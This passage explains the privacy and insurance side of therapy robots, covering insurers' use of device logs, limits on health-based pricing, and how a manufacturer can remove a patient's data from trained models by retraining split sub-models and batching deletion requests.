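US clinics can send insurers the records needed for payment without asking the patient. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, already uses device logs to decide on coverage. It continues to pay for a sleep apnoea breathing machine only if the patient uses it for at least four hours a night on 70% of nights over a 30-day period. A similar rule for therapy robots would make it even more important to log a refusal or a broken sensor correctly, because a patient could lose her treatment over a row of zeros in the log.

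Health insurers in the US individual market cannot charge more because of someone's health, but life, disability and long-term care insurers generally can. A robot's estimate that a user's walking is declining would interest those insurers, although it may be too uncertain for a therapist to judge whether the user has really changed. The EU's European Health Data Space rules will ban reusing health data to exclude people from insurance, mostly from 2029. Until then, the most direct protection is a contract that bars the manufacturer from selling or sharing individual estimates.

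### Deleting a patient from a trained model

When a patient asks for deletion, the manufacturer can erase her recordings and her patient model, but removing her data's influence on the shared model is harder. European data protection authorities concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so the manufacturer may have to assess whether anyone could extract information about her from the shared model. In 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission made the company formerly known as Weight Watchers destroy algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without parental consent.

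Retraining without her data is the most reliable method, and splitting the data reduces the work. If a developer divides 2,000 patients into 20 groups and trains a separate model on each, removing one patient means retraining only one model, or 5% of the work. Handling ten random requests together would mean retraining about eight models instead of ten, so it makes sense to process requests in batches. However, each model learns from only 100 people, which may reduce accuracy for rare kinds of patient.

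Every retrained model is also a new software version, so the change plan should list retraining after a deletion as a permitted change, with the same pass marks as any other update. Deletion rights have limits, because a manufacturer may have to keep records of an injury for the regulator. The consent form should explain this limit before the first session, while the patient can still refuse.
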